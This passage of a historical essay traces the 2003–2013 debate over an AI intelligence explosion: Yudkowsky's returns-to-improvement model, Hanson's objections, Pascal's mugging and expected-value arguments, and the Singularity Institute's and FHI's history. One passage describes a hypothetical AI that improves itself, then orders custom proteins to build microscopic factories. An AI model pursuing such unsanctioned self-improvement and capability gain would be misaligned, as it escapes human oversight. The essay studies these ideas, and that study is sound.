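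Hanson largely ignored the second claim and questioned the third in his reply, which was printed after the chapter and copied in full in the blog post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*. He argued that the fears in the chapter have little to do with AI. As the growth of human power has sped up, so has change in values, and each generation therefore sees more of its descendants' unfamiliar values within its own lifetime. He thought it hardly mattered whether those descendants were made of flesh or silicon. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted progress to slow down until designers could give AI a stable set of good values. Hanson called this "value totalitarianism" and was wary of the concentration of power it would need, although he agreed that the proposal deserved consideration.

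The post replies that one could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our "child", and nobody would think it deserved a child's freedom. Hanson would need to show that AI resembles a descendant in the ways that matter. A commenter adds that human generations have disagreed about gods and wars but have rarely wanted to exterminate their parents. These objections don't refute Hanson's general point about changing values, but that point reassures only people who expect AI's values to be about as close to ours as our grandchildren's will be.

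### The multiplication factor

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 93-page report that MIRI released in 2013, deals directly with the size of the returns. He chose the title because microeconomics studies how people and firms invest to get the best return, and he thought a self-improving AI would face the same problem.

Physicists write *k* for the rate at which neutrons multiply in a nuclear pile, which was 1.0006 in Fermi's. Yudkowsky borrowed it for the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. If the first round brings a gain of 1, the total after *n* rounds is

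1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ = (kⁿ − 1) / (k − 1)

| Rounds | Total gain if *k* = 0.9 | Total gain if *k* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 15.9 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,164 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 137,796 |

If the first round of improvement yields a gain of 1 and each later round yields 0.9 times the gain before it, the total never passes 10. With a multiplier of 1.1, the total grows without limit, though an observer with imprecise measurements could hardly tell the two cases apart after three rounds.

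Yudkowsky illustrated the importance of short rounds of reinvestment by comparing an investment that multiplies a sum by 100 in a year with one that multiplies it by only 1.001 every hour, which compounds to about 6,300-fold over the year. He therefore expected an AI to leave chip factories until last.

He described three cases, while warning that a real AI might fall anywhere between them:

**Fizzle (*k* below 1).** In many problems in computer science, each equal gain in performance takes a multiple of the previous effort. An AI that spends an amount of work *w* on itself then gains only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000,000, the gain is 13.8155, using natural logarithms. If the AI adds that gain to its work and tries again, it gets log(1,000,013.8), which is still 13.8155 to four decimal places, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. In the accompanying scenario, engineers can build a machine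 as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have already been made and a million such machines do little more than one. AI isn't worth its cost, and life continues mostly as before.

**Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** The world economy has grown exponentially for many decades by reinvesting what clever people produce. If AI workers behave like human ones, they will gradually speed up this growth. No single AI will contribute more than a small part of the total, so the world economy will drive progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.

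In an **explosion**, *k* is far above 1 and the rounds are short. People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or redesign their neurons, but an AI could improve its equivalents of both. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI improves its software until it can predict how proteins fold, then orders custom proteins by email from commercial laboratories and uses them to build microscopic factories.

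Yudkowsky had treated predicting protein structure as a milestone for an AI already far along in improving itself, but DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program that people designed, made accurate predictions in 2020. Success at the problem was therefore a poor sign of an approaching explosion. The fizzle scenario has also fared badly. Language models do tend to need a multiple of the computing power for each equal improvement in how well they predict text, much as the argument assumes, but companies have found the improvements well worth the money.

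An AI's *k* can also change. Adding uranium to a pile raises *k*, and Yudkowsky thought that adding computers might push an AI from below 1 to above it, since each improvement to its program would then have a larger effect. He saw no way to estimate how likely that was. He also doubted that starting with a slow AI on an enormous computer would be a safe way to give people time to react, because any better algorithm the AI found would immediately have all that hardware to run on.

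### Reading the historical evidence

Yudkowsky's main evidence against a fizzle was human evolution. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzees', and moving from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as moving from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The returns on brain improvements therefore don't seem to have fallen sharply.

He also argued from the energy that brains use, which in humans is about 20% of the body's total. A mutation might allow a brain to do the same thinking with fewer neurons. If extra thinking were of little use, or extra neurons added little thinking, evolution would then have shrunk the brain to save energy. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so extra neurons must have added enough thinking, and that thinking must have been useful enough, to justify the energy. Similarly, when lamps become more efficient, people sometimes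 use so much more light that they spend more on electricity than before.

A sceptic can reply that people reached the Moon because millions shared knowledge through speech and writing, and that a species gains language only once. If so, a cleverer AI would not be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky answered that humans may be barely past the threshold for sharing knowledge, because AIs could copy whole skills to one another, while people need years to teach a skill. The sceptic can reply that the first small amount of sharing may have brought most of the benefit. Yudkowsky admitted that growth records can't easily settle the point, but he found it hard to believe that such a young species had already crossed every important threshold.

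Evidence from chess programs supports both sides. A program's rating rises only linearly as its computing power grows exponentially, which seems to support the fizzle argument. But programmers also found better algorithms. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. By the standard rating formula, a player with that rating advantage should score about 95% against the weaker one.

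A lead of 400 rating points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 means a hundred to one, so linear growth in rating points is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether returns are diminishing therefore depends on whether one measures rating points or odds, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence in general.

Intel had to spend exponentially more on research to keep its chips improving in line with Moore's law, which suggests that the problems were getting harder. Yudkowsky emphasised that the power of the chips grew even faster than the spending. Shulman pointed out to him that if Intel's staff had grown as fast as the power of its chips, the company would have employed hundreds of millions of people.

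Science as a whole supports the sceptics better. The number of papers published worldwide doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He cited an estimate that productivity growth in the United States fell from 0.75% a year before the 1970s to 0.25% afterwards. He thought this was because scientific institutions waste the effort of additional researchers, a problem AIs might avoid. He also mentioned that later discoveries may be harder, in which case AIs doing research would face the same difficulty.

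### A research programme that few took up

Yudkowsky thought a good theory has to account for every example on this list, since all of them are true at once, and that one should not pick a favourite and extend its curve. He proposed that each side write down its return curves, showing how much progress to expect from a given amount of computing power, researchers' time and researchers' ability. Each side would then discard the curves that were inconsistent with history, and could use any that remained to ask what happens when AI supplies the ability.

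A theory is plainly wrong if it implies that ten chimpanzees could do one person's intellectual work, or that every substantial gain in intelligence requires a brain a hundred times larger. To keep the problem manageable, Yudkowsky left out politics and assumed an AI whose goal was to improve itself as fast as it could. He did not expect the method to give a date for the explosion.

Critics thought the subject was too far removed from anything observable, as Hanson had in 2008. For example, people can count the transistors on a chip but can't directly measure how difficult it is to design. In a post about the 2008 debate, Econlib (2013) objected more bluntly that observation teaches more about the world than imagination does, and that people have only imagined a mind that makes itself ever smarter. Yudkowsky answered this kind of criticism with the Lucas critique.

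That answer justifies looking for causes, but it doesn't provide the data needed to identify them. The most important unknown is how much faster research goes when the researchers are more intelligent. Human brains have stayed nearly the same throughout the history of technology, as Yudkowsky stressed, so that history contains almost no variation from which to estimate the effect. Curves that fit the past equally well can give very different predictions about AI. Brains did vary over the course of evolution, but natural selection produced those changes, and that process didn't become more intelligent as brains improved.

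Hanson had not changed his mind by 2016. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces his description of the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds one big innovation in software and pulls ahead of everyone else. Hanson had also responded to a draft of Yudkowsky's report, explaining that leaving faster and better-designed minds out of his economic models didn't mean he thought their effects were negligible, since every model has to leave out something important.

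MIRI presented the report as an open problem and set up a public discussion and a private mailing list for people who wanted to work on it. This effort does not seem to have produced an agreed set of curves, and MIRI's own researchers worked mainly on the mathematics of self-modifying agents. Economists and AI forecasters later estimated some of the returns from data on real research, roughly as Yudkowsky had asked, but they used simpler equations than his programme required.

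## Expected value and the case for acting under uncertainty, 2003 to 2013

Nobody could show that the returns to intelligence were large enough for an explosion, so people who gave money or time to the subject needed another reason. Many argued from expected utility that even an unlikely intelligence explosion deserved attention, because so much depended on how it went. Critics soon pointed out that the same reasoning could justify almost anything.

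### From the size of the future to a priority

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live if civilisation spread beyond the Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. He took it that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that 10¹⁷ would be enough to simulate a human brain. The number of minds that could run at once is then

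10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

Each century of delay in settling the supercluster therefore prevents about 10³⁸ possible lives, or 10²⁹ a second. If only biological humans count, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should concentrate on reducing existential risk, even though the loss from delay seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. An existential risk is the risk of an event that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if the future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it. Raising the probability of losing the whole future by one percentage point causes the same expected loss. According to the encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste*, people who use the phrase today usually mean the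 loss from never expanding, rather than the loss from delay.

The comparison depends on counting lives in the distant future as much as present ones. Bostrom thought his conclusion could still hold if the future were discounted somewhat. But if each year counts for 1% less than the year before, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth only about one year of delay rather than ten million.

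It also matters whether failing to create people is a loss. Some people care only about those who exist or will exist anyway. On that view, Bostrom calculated, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. He added that there was at least a 1% chance that some of them would live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies. Someone who holds this view has to balance safety against speed, because people die of old age during any delay.

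The same 10³⁸ lives are at stake in every effort to prevent extinction, whether from AI or from asteroids, so the choice between them depends on how far each lowers the risk. The stakes also multiply any harm a project does. A commenter on GiveWell's 2010 blog post *Singularity Summit* asked what would happen if a charity caused the end of life while trying to prevent it.

### What a dollar might buy

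In 2011 some participants in a rationality workshop tried to estimate what a dollar could do about AI. The *LessWrong* post *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* describes their model. One AI researcher, chosen at random from the whole field, has the insight that makes AI possible, and humanity survives only if that researcher takes safety seriously. They put the risk from AI at 10%, and guessed that a hundred good papers would win over 30% of researchers. Each paper would cost $100,000, roughly the cost of a graduate student for a year. The whole programme would therefore cost $10 million and cut the risk by three percentage points. Per dollar, that is

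(0.1 × 0.3) / (100 × 100,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁹

or three in a billion. Multiplied by the seven billion people then alive, it comes to 21 lives per dollar, or about five cents a life. (The post says "a little over two", which is an arithmetic slip.)

The model assumes that persuading researchers to take safety seriously is enough. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that a persuaded researcher still doesn't know how to build a safe AI. At best, he said, the researcher gives up and somebody else builds a dangerous AI a little later. Another commenter replied that persuaded researchers might start working on safety themselves, and that universities employ far more clever people than the institute ever would. A third pointed out that careless projects tend to be faster, so the winner isn't a random draw from all the projects.

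The commenter GuySrinivasan tried to quantify these doubts. He divided the estimate by 10 because someone else would probably have the same insight before the careful researcher could finish a safe AI, and again by about 30 because few of those persuaded would be careful in the right way. Another commenter asked where the 10% risk had come from and suggested 0.000001% instead.

| Assumptions | Present lives saved per dollar | Cost per life |
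|---|---|---|
| As in the post | 21 | 5 cents |
| Persuasion 300 times less useful | 0.07 | $14 |
| Risk of 0.000001% | 0.0000021 | $480,000 |
| Both changes | 0.000000007 | $140 million |

The estimate of the risk matters most, but the post gives no argument for it. A commenter wrote that the model was not the Singularity Institute's own, and that convincing 30% of researchers would increase safety by much less than 30%.

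With both changes, a dollar still lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁸. If the lives at stake include Bostrom's 10³⁸ for just one future century, the dollar saves an expected 10²⁰ of them. Once the whole future counts, hardly any correction to the model can change the conclusion. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had complained about this in the 2010 discussion on the GiveWell blog, writing that the arguments he heard for such charities would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world or the people running the project.

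### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. A common reply is that some other possible god might punish the same belief, and that the infinite rewards and punishments cancel out. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a finite version that is harder to dismiss. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an enormous number of people if the victim refuses. The threat is almost certainly false, but the number of people can be so large that the expected loss from refusing is still enormous.

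The difficulty comes from a standard way of making Occam's razor precise. If the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis is *K* bits long, the hypothesis has a probability of about 2^(−K) before any evidence. In a later post, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky worked through two cases. If the stranger claims that 10¹⁰⁰ lives are at stake, a 332-bit description makes the probability low enough to offset the stakes, since 2^(−332) is about 10^(−100), and describing the stranger's universe could easily take that many bits. If the stranger claims 10^(10¹⁰⁰) lives, the description would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits. But a very short program can specify that number, so the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks.

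Yudkowsky was worried mainly about machines. A person would dismiss the stranger, but an AI that strictly followed this rule would have no separate common sense to overrule its answer. Even a slight difference between the chance that paying saves people and the chance that it kills them would outweigh all the AI's other goals, and Yudkowsky had no solution to this problem.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue with smaller numbers. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magic powers, and Pascal assigns a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ to the mugger having them and keeping any promise he makes. The mugger then promises 10¹⁸ happy days in return for the wallet. Pascal's expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

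Pascal's mistake may be that he names one probability for every promise, however large. Earlier in the dialogue, he more carefully gives the mugger a one in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the money, but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times. If his probabilities fell as fast as the promises grew, he would keep his wallet. Yudkowsky later objected that a payoff of 10¹⁸ is too small to create the problem, because he would happily give a random stranger's claim to magic powers a probability below one in 10¹⁸.

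### Sums that never settle

Similar trouble arises without a mugger. Suppose an agent considers an endless list of possible worlds, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and payoffs of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each world adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total grows without limit. If every other payoff is a loss, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never converges. Either way, the agent can't say that one act is better than another.

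Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University, proved that this is the normal case for a certain kind of ideal agent. The agent gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could produce, and that probability never falls below a limit that a program can calculate from the environment's description. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, showed that if such an agent has a computable utility function *U*, its expected utility

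Σ p(*f*) × U(*f*(*k*))

converges if and only if U is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how good or bad anything can be. Here *f* runs over the possible environments, p(*f*) is the probability of each and *f*(*k*) is its response to the action *k*.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended this to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, and whose utility depends on everything it will ever observe. If a program can find observations that guarantee utility above any level one names, then the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If a program can do the same for losses as well, it is always undefined. The proof goes roughly as follows:

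1. Let B(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs prints before it stops. B eventually overtakes any function that a program can compute, and does so infinitely often.
2. For each *n*, take the program that prints B(*n*) and build from it an environment worth at least B(*n*) to the agent.
3. The probability of this environment is at least 1/R(*n*), where R is some function that a program can compute.
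4. B(*n*) is at least as large as R(*n*) infinitely often, so infinitely many environments each add at least 1 to the sum. It therefore can't converge to a finite value.

De Blanc suggested several ways to avoid the problem. The agent could consider fewer environments, or care about the world and not only about its observations, in which case the proof doesn't apply. The simplest is to give the agent a bounded utility function, so that no mugger can promise more than the limit. But the limit also weakens Bostrom's argument, because if saving everyone alive today already comes close to it, saving 10³⁸ others adds little.

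Bounds don't remove every difficulty with endless futures. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of an agent that must press a button at some point but always does better by waiting one more step, so it has no best policy. The paper therefore requires utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference.

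Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" or "reckless" if it prefers a tiny chance of a vast good to the certainty of a large one. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed how hard this is to avoid. Someone certain to save 1,000 people could exchange that certainty for a 99% chance of saving a million, then keep making exchanges that multiply the number saved by 1,000 and the probability by 0.99. Each exchange looks like an improvement, but after 2,000 of them the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. Avoiding that result requires either refusing some exchange, however great the gain, or denying that a series of improvements makes things better overall.

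*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) recommends ignoring probabilities below some threshold, but admits that the choice of threshold is partly arbitrary. A threshold could also give the wrong answer about joint efforts. Each of ten million donors might ignore a three-in-a-billion reduction in risk, although together they would cut the risk by three percentage points. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* instead defends being almost certain that the mugger's claim is false, but concedes that some long shots would still be worth taking.

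### Karnofsky's adjustment

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky argued that the mistake came earlier, in treating a rough estimate as an expected value. One of his examples is a website that ranks beers by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. This keeps a high rating closer to the average when there is less evidence for it. A beer with three reviews of 5 scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

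For charities, he combined the estimate with a prior, which is what one would expect before seeing it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. If the prior is a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the estimate is *x* with an error of standard deviation *t*, the adjusted value is

(m/s² + x/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

Suppose *m* is 0, *s* is 1 and someone estimates the value of an act at 10. If *t* is 0.5, the adjusted value is 8. It falls to 5 if *t* is 1, to 1 if *t* is 3 and to about 0.1 if *t* is 10. For a mugger's promise of *X*, Karnofsky set the error *t* equal to *X*, which gives an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1). A promise of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a promise of 1,000 about 0.001, so the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating.

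The same method shrinks the workshop's estimate drastically. Suppose a typical good charity saves a life for $1,000, charities commonly differ from this by a factor of ten, and the workshop's figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. The workshop's figure of 21 lives per dollar is 21,000 times the typical charity's rate. Applying the formula to the logarithms of these figures reduces that multiple to about 2.7.

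The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments that estimates need adjusting, but thought a bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale, was the wrong prior for the mugger. On an ordinary bell curve, the chance of a value more than ten standard deviations above the mean is less than one in 10²³, so extreme claims remain improbable almost regardless of the estimate. With a prior on which large effects are merely rare, estimates need much less adjustment. Karnofsky based his prior on ordinary experience of what actions achieve, and someone who thinks AI makes this an unusual time will not accept it. This dispute resembles the one between Hanson and Yudkowsky over which past cases to use.

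Ord also pointed out that correcting an estimate is not an argument against maximising expected value. Amodei replied that expected value may be the right goal, but that explicit calculations of it are usually misleading in practice because they are too hard to do well.

### Whether the probabilities were tiny

People close to the Singularity Institute mostly denied that they were relying on tiny probabilities. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky complained that people had begun to use "Pascal's mugging" for any charity with high stakes. He argued that Pascal's wager fails because its probability is low, and that high stakes don't make a probability low. In his view, if the whole future depends on what people do now, there should be plenty of opportunities with a reasonable chance of affecting it, and no need to consider those with only a remote chance.

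One might reply that it is suspiciously unlikely that we would be in such a position. Hanson had proposed a penalty of this kind because very few people can ever control the fate of *N* others, so the chance of being one of them is at most about 1/*N*. This defeats the mugger, because doubling the number of people he promises to save halves the probability that he can do it. Yudkowsky calculated that if the future could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, the prior chance of being among the hundred billion people who determine its fate is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming a prior that low takes only 226 bits of evidence, and the eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. For much larger numbers, however, the penalty has an absurd consequence, because one would have to disbelieve a mugger who offered to save 10^(10¹⁰⁰) people even if he tore open the sky to prove his powers.

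In 2010, in the discussion on the GiveWell blog, Beckstead pointed out that one vote has about a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election in some American states, yet people don't regard voting as a case of Pascal's mugging. He thought a lifetime of well-chosen donations could plausibly lower existential risk by one in a billion, which is equivalent to a one in ten million chance of lowering it by one percentage point. *Most small probabilities aren’t Pascalian* adds that most people who work on AI safety don't consider the risk remote, and that Pascal's problem hardly arises for a risk of one in ten or one in a hundred.

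These replies show that a small effect per dollar is no objection in itself. The workshop's model gets three in a billion per dollar by dividing a programme's effect of three percentage points by its $10 million budget. Karnofsky's objection was different. He told Beckstead that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. By a mugging he meant a case where he had no real sense of the probability. Beckstead answered that one can often be confident of a lower limit without knowing the exact figure. Karnofsky replied that he couldn't comfortably put the institute's chance of success above any threshold. A lower limit is easier to defend for the danger of AI than for a particular group's ability to reduce it, and the institute's ability to do so was a main subject of Karnofsky's 2012 review.

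Later philosophers have made the mugger harder to dismiss as a liar. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer and claims no magic powers. He argues that everyday acts have a minute chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. Yudkowsky's best answer would be that the money is more likely to affect that future if spent elsewhere, but this answer again requires estimating what some other project can achieve.

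### Which questions were worth answering

If the estimates are so uncertain, it may be better to improve them before acting. Decision theory can also be used to calculate how much better estimates are worth. In the earlier example, a flood would cost a town 1,000, its chance was 1% and a wall costing 1 would halve that chance. The town should build the wall, for an expected utility of −6. Now suppose the 1% is an average of two equally likely possibilities, 1.9% and 0.1%, and a survey would settle which is true. At 1.9% the town should build the wall, for an expected utility of −10.5. At 0.1% it should not, for an expected utility of −1. The average is −5.75, compared with −6 without the survey, so the survey is worth up to 0.25. If the two possibilities were 1.5% and 0.5%, the town should build the wall in both cases, so the survey would be worth nothing.

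Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to his own subject at the end of his 2013 report. He thought it would be extremely useful to know when AI would arrive, but doubted that research could narrow the range much. Moravec had forecast the growth of computing power fairly well, but nobody knew how much of it AI would need, and "a predictable number times an unpredictable number is an unpredictable number". Yudkowsky's and Shulman's median dates for AI's arrival were 45 years apart.

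He saw more value in questions that might have an answer and would change his plans:

- Could an AI less intelligent than a person start an intelligence explosion, because it can modify itself more easily? If so, people should start worrying earlier.
- How fast does an AI improve once it is near human level? This determines whether the world has time to react after it notices.
- Is early progress smooth or jerky? If it is smooth, a system that is improving slowly is less of a concern.

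By this standard, a formal model of whether an explosion would happen at all was worth little to Yudkowsky, because he already expected one and confirmation wouldn't change what he did. He wrote that evidence he was wrong would be very valuable, but that he would be surprised to get it. This reasoning is weak because it uses a person's own probabilities, so an overconfident person will always undervalue checking. Yudkowsky did think the model was worth building for outsiders, who were less sure than he was. Either answer could change whether an undecided donor funded the institute.

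## How the institutes worked and what they produced, 2009 to 2013

The Singularity Institute was a small charity that depended on a few large donors. In February 2011 its staff told GiveWell that it spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. The investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 of this. Another donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The staff said he had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and couldn't find one.

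Yudkowsky earned $80,000 a year, Salamon $36,000 and Michael Vassar, the president, $60,000. Amy Willey, who ran operations, earned about $50,000. She had arrived as an intern in September 2009 and uncovered a theft two months later. De Blanc and Rayhawk worked for room and board plus $1,500 a month.

In February 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction novel in which Harry has been brought up on science. According to Timelines, several of the institute's larger donors first came across the institute through the novel.

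### Visitors, associates and the Summit

The institute started its Visiting Fellows programme in 2009, and that summer 15 *LessWrong* readers shared a house in Santa Clara, California. Later fellows came for a few months at a time and received at least room and board. By early 2011 they were working on decision theory, models of friendliness and why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations. The programme cost about $15,000 a month, which would be $180,000 over a full year, more than a third of the institute's spending. The staff told GiveWell that it had almost paid for itself in donations. The programme ended in March 2011, and the institute ran a "Rationality Boot Camp" that summer.

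The Singularity Institute also had research associates, outsiders who worked on its research problems. Its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) introduces four new ones: a mathematics student in Vienna, a Google employee, a Stanford mathematics graduate and a retired scientist from Wisconsin.

The institute's best-known activity was the Singularity Summit, a conference it held every year from 2006 to 2012. By 2011 the Summit attracted about 1,000 people and made a small profit. Speakers included Kurzweil, the physicist Stephen Wolfram and Peter Norvig, co-author of the leading AI textbook. Many of them didn't share the institute's views, so the Summit did more to make the subject respectable than to spread the institute's argument. It also brought in new researchers. According to the institute, Chalmers was one of the speakers who went on to do relevant work.

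### What the institute planned to find out

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), updated that August, calls the institute the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The plan's four research aims were to state the open problems clearly, recruit people able to solve them, work on the solutions, and estimate the size of the risk from AI at the time. The last aim included modelling in detail how an intelligence explosion might come about.

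The institute planned to recruit at universities, mathematics olympiads and programming contests. With another $500,000 a year, it would hire two more full-time researchers, offer large prizes for solving important problems and run a two-week summer school for young mathematicians. Without that money, it planned to do less, and Yudkowsky would return to research only after finishing his books on rationality. The institute also planned to arrange credit, because it sometimes ran short of cash when paying staff or renting a hall.

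Muehlhauser joined as an intern in April 2011 and was running the institute by November. Soon afterwards he published a list of open problems, which he divided into three groups:

- **Safe designs.** If an AI considers rewriting the way it makes decisions, how can it be sure that the change won't lower its expected utility? And if its goal refers to solid objects, what should it do when it learns that physics describes the world in other terms?
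- **Safe goals.** People's wishes are inconsistent, so how could anyone derive a goal from them? And whose wishes should count?
- **Strategy.** How well can anyone predict the arrival of AI? What would prevent an arms race? Are some results too dangerous to publish?

Muehlhauser called the list a first step. He thought defining each problem was part of the work, and that none was yet close to a precise mathematical statement.

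### What it published

The publication list of MIRI has 48 items dated 2009 to 2013. Sorted by where each one eventually appeared, they break down as follows:

| Year | Working papers, preprints and reports | Conference papers | Book chapters | Journal articles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2010 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2011 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2012 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
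| 2013 | 16 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 25 | 14 | 3 | 6 | 48 |

Just over half of these never appeared in a journal, a book or a conference programme. Two of the three journal articles dated 2013 did not appear in a journal until later. All three chapters are in *Singularity Hypotheses*, which MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) describes as peer reviewed. Conferences usually review papers too, though less thoroughly than journals.

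The list also makes the institute look larger than it was, because it includes work by associates and by people at FHI. Shulman was an author of 8 of the 15 items from 2009 and 2010, so the output depended heavily on him.

But the list leaves out most of what the institute produced for the public. According to the December 2012 newsletter, *LessWrong* had published more than 50 pieces of original research since 2008, in philosophy, decision theory and mathematical logic. The institute also built software, including The Uncertain Future, and in 2013 published two e-books about the intelligence explosion, one of them the collected Hanson–Yudkowsky debate.

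Many planned papers were late or never appeared. In a 2010 fundraising drive, the institute had listed research projects for donors to support, but most donors gave to general funds, and only two papers received earmarked donations. Shulman reviewed the projects in 2011 after someone asked about them. A paper on whether human goals are coherent had appeared at a conference in 2010, and so had the one on economic growth with software minds, though it wasn't yet a journal article. A conference had accepted a paper on containing a superintelligence, but the organisers then cancelled the event. Two others, on brain emulation and on collective action, were awaiting decisions from editors. An outside author had agreed to write about philanthropy and AI risk but never delivered, and the person who took over hadn't finished.

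Shulman blamed the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. The institute had expected skilled visitors to make progress on the papers more easily than they did. He said its system for reporting back to donors had also failed badly. Yudkowsky had written about the planning fallacy in 2006, but knowing about it evidently didn't prevent it. An estimate based on how long academic papers usually take would probably have been more accurate. But Shulman pointed out that the institute's researchers had also written papers that nobody had promised, such as his paper with Bostrom on evolution and the difficulty of AI.

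Much of the thinking about strategy was never written up. After the 2011 Summit, the institute held a two-day workshop on whether humanity should speed up work on brain emulation. The participants' best guess was that it should not, mainly because doing so would bring superhuman machines sooner. They reached this view even though they put the chance of a good outcome at about 14% if programmers wrote an AI from scratch before anyone emulated a brain.

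When the institute published a short report of the workshop, a reader asked why there was so little discussion of strategy on *LessWrong*. A member of the institute answered that almost none of its strategy work was public, although its researchers had spent thousands of hours discussing strategy with people at FHI. In January 2012 alone they had held a series of ten-hour meetings. Talking is quicker than writing papers and lets a small group settle a good deal, but people outside the group can't check the reasoning.

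Secrecy was sometimes deliberate. One participant in the same discussion had mostly stopped working on decision theory because he thought the work would help people build dangerous AI as much as safe AI. Another replied that decision theory can't be separated from the theory of friendly AI, and that failure would be certain if everyone stopped developing that theory.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

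FHI, which Bostrom directed, worked on many of the same questions as part of Oxford University's philosophy faculty. Some of its researchers had trained in other fields, Sandberg in computational neuroscience and Armstrong in mathematics.

Muehlhauser argued in 2012 that the two institutes complemented each other. Oxford's name helped FHI publish in journals and get the attention of officials, while the Singularity Institute could hire people without the usual qualifications and try stranger projects. Bostrom said much the same, and thought that if one were about to collapse, donors should probably support that one. Researchers also moved between the institutes, and FHI hired Daniel Dewey, one of the Singularity Institute's research associates.

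FHI's output was more conventional. It included journal articles, technical reports and edited books such as *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Much of the strategy discussion of these years went into Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which became a bestseller. In it, Bostrom expresses the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort spent on improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI does most of the design work, its optimisation power grows with its intelligence. If the two are proportional and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the two effects cancel and intelligence rises at a steady rate. This clearly states the question about returns that Yudkowsky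 had raised the year before, but Bostrom had no measurements of recalcitrance to answer it with.

FHI's place within the university had given it its standing, but also led to its closure. In its closing statement in April 2024, FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" within the philosophy faculty, which had stopped it from hiring or raising money in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Sandberg later wrote that FHI had put too little effort into university politics and its relations with the faculty.

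### Goertzel's objection

Ben Goertzel, a former research director of the Singularity Institute, wrote one of the first detailed criticisms of it. He had led OpenCog, an open-source AI project that the institute helped fund from 2008, and gave up his title at the institute in 2010 after it lost interest in the project. In an essay published by the IEET that October, he rejected what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AI without a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race.

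Goertzel said he couldn't find a clear argument for this idea anywhere, so he put one together:

1. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
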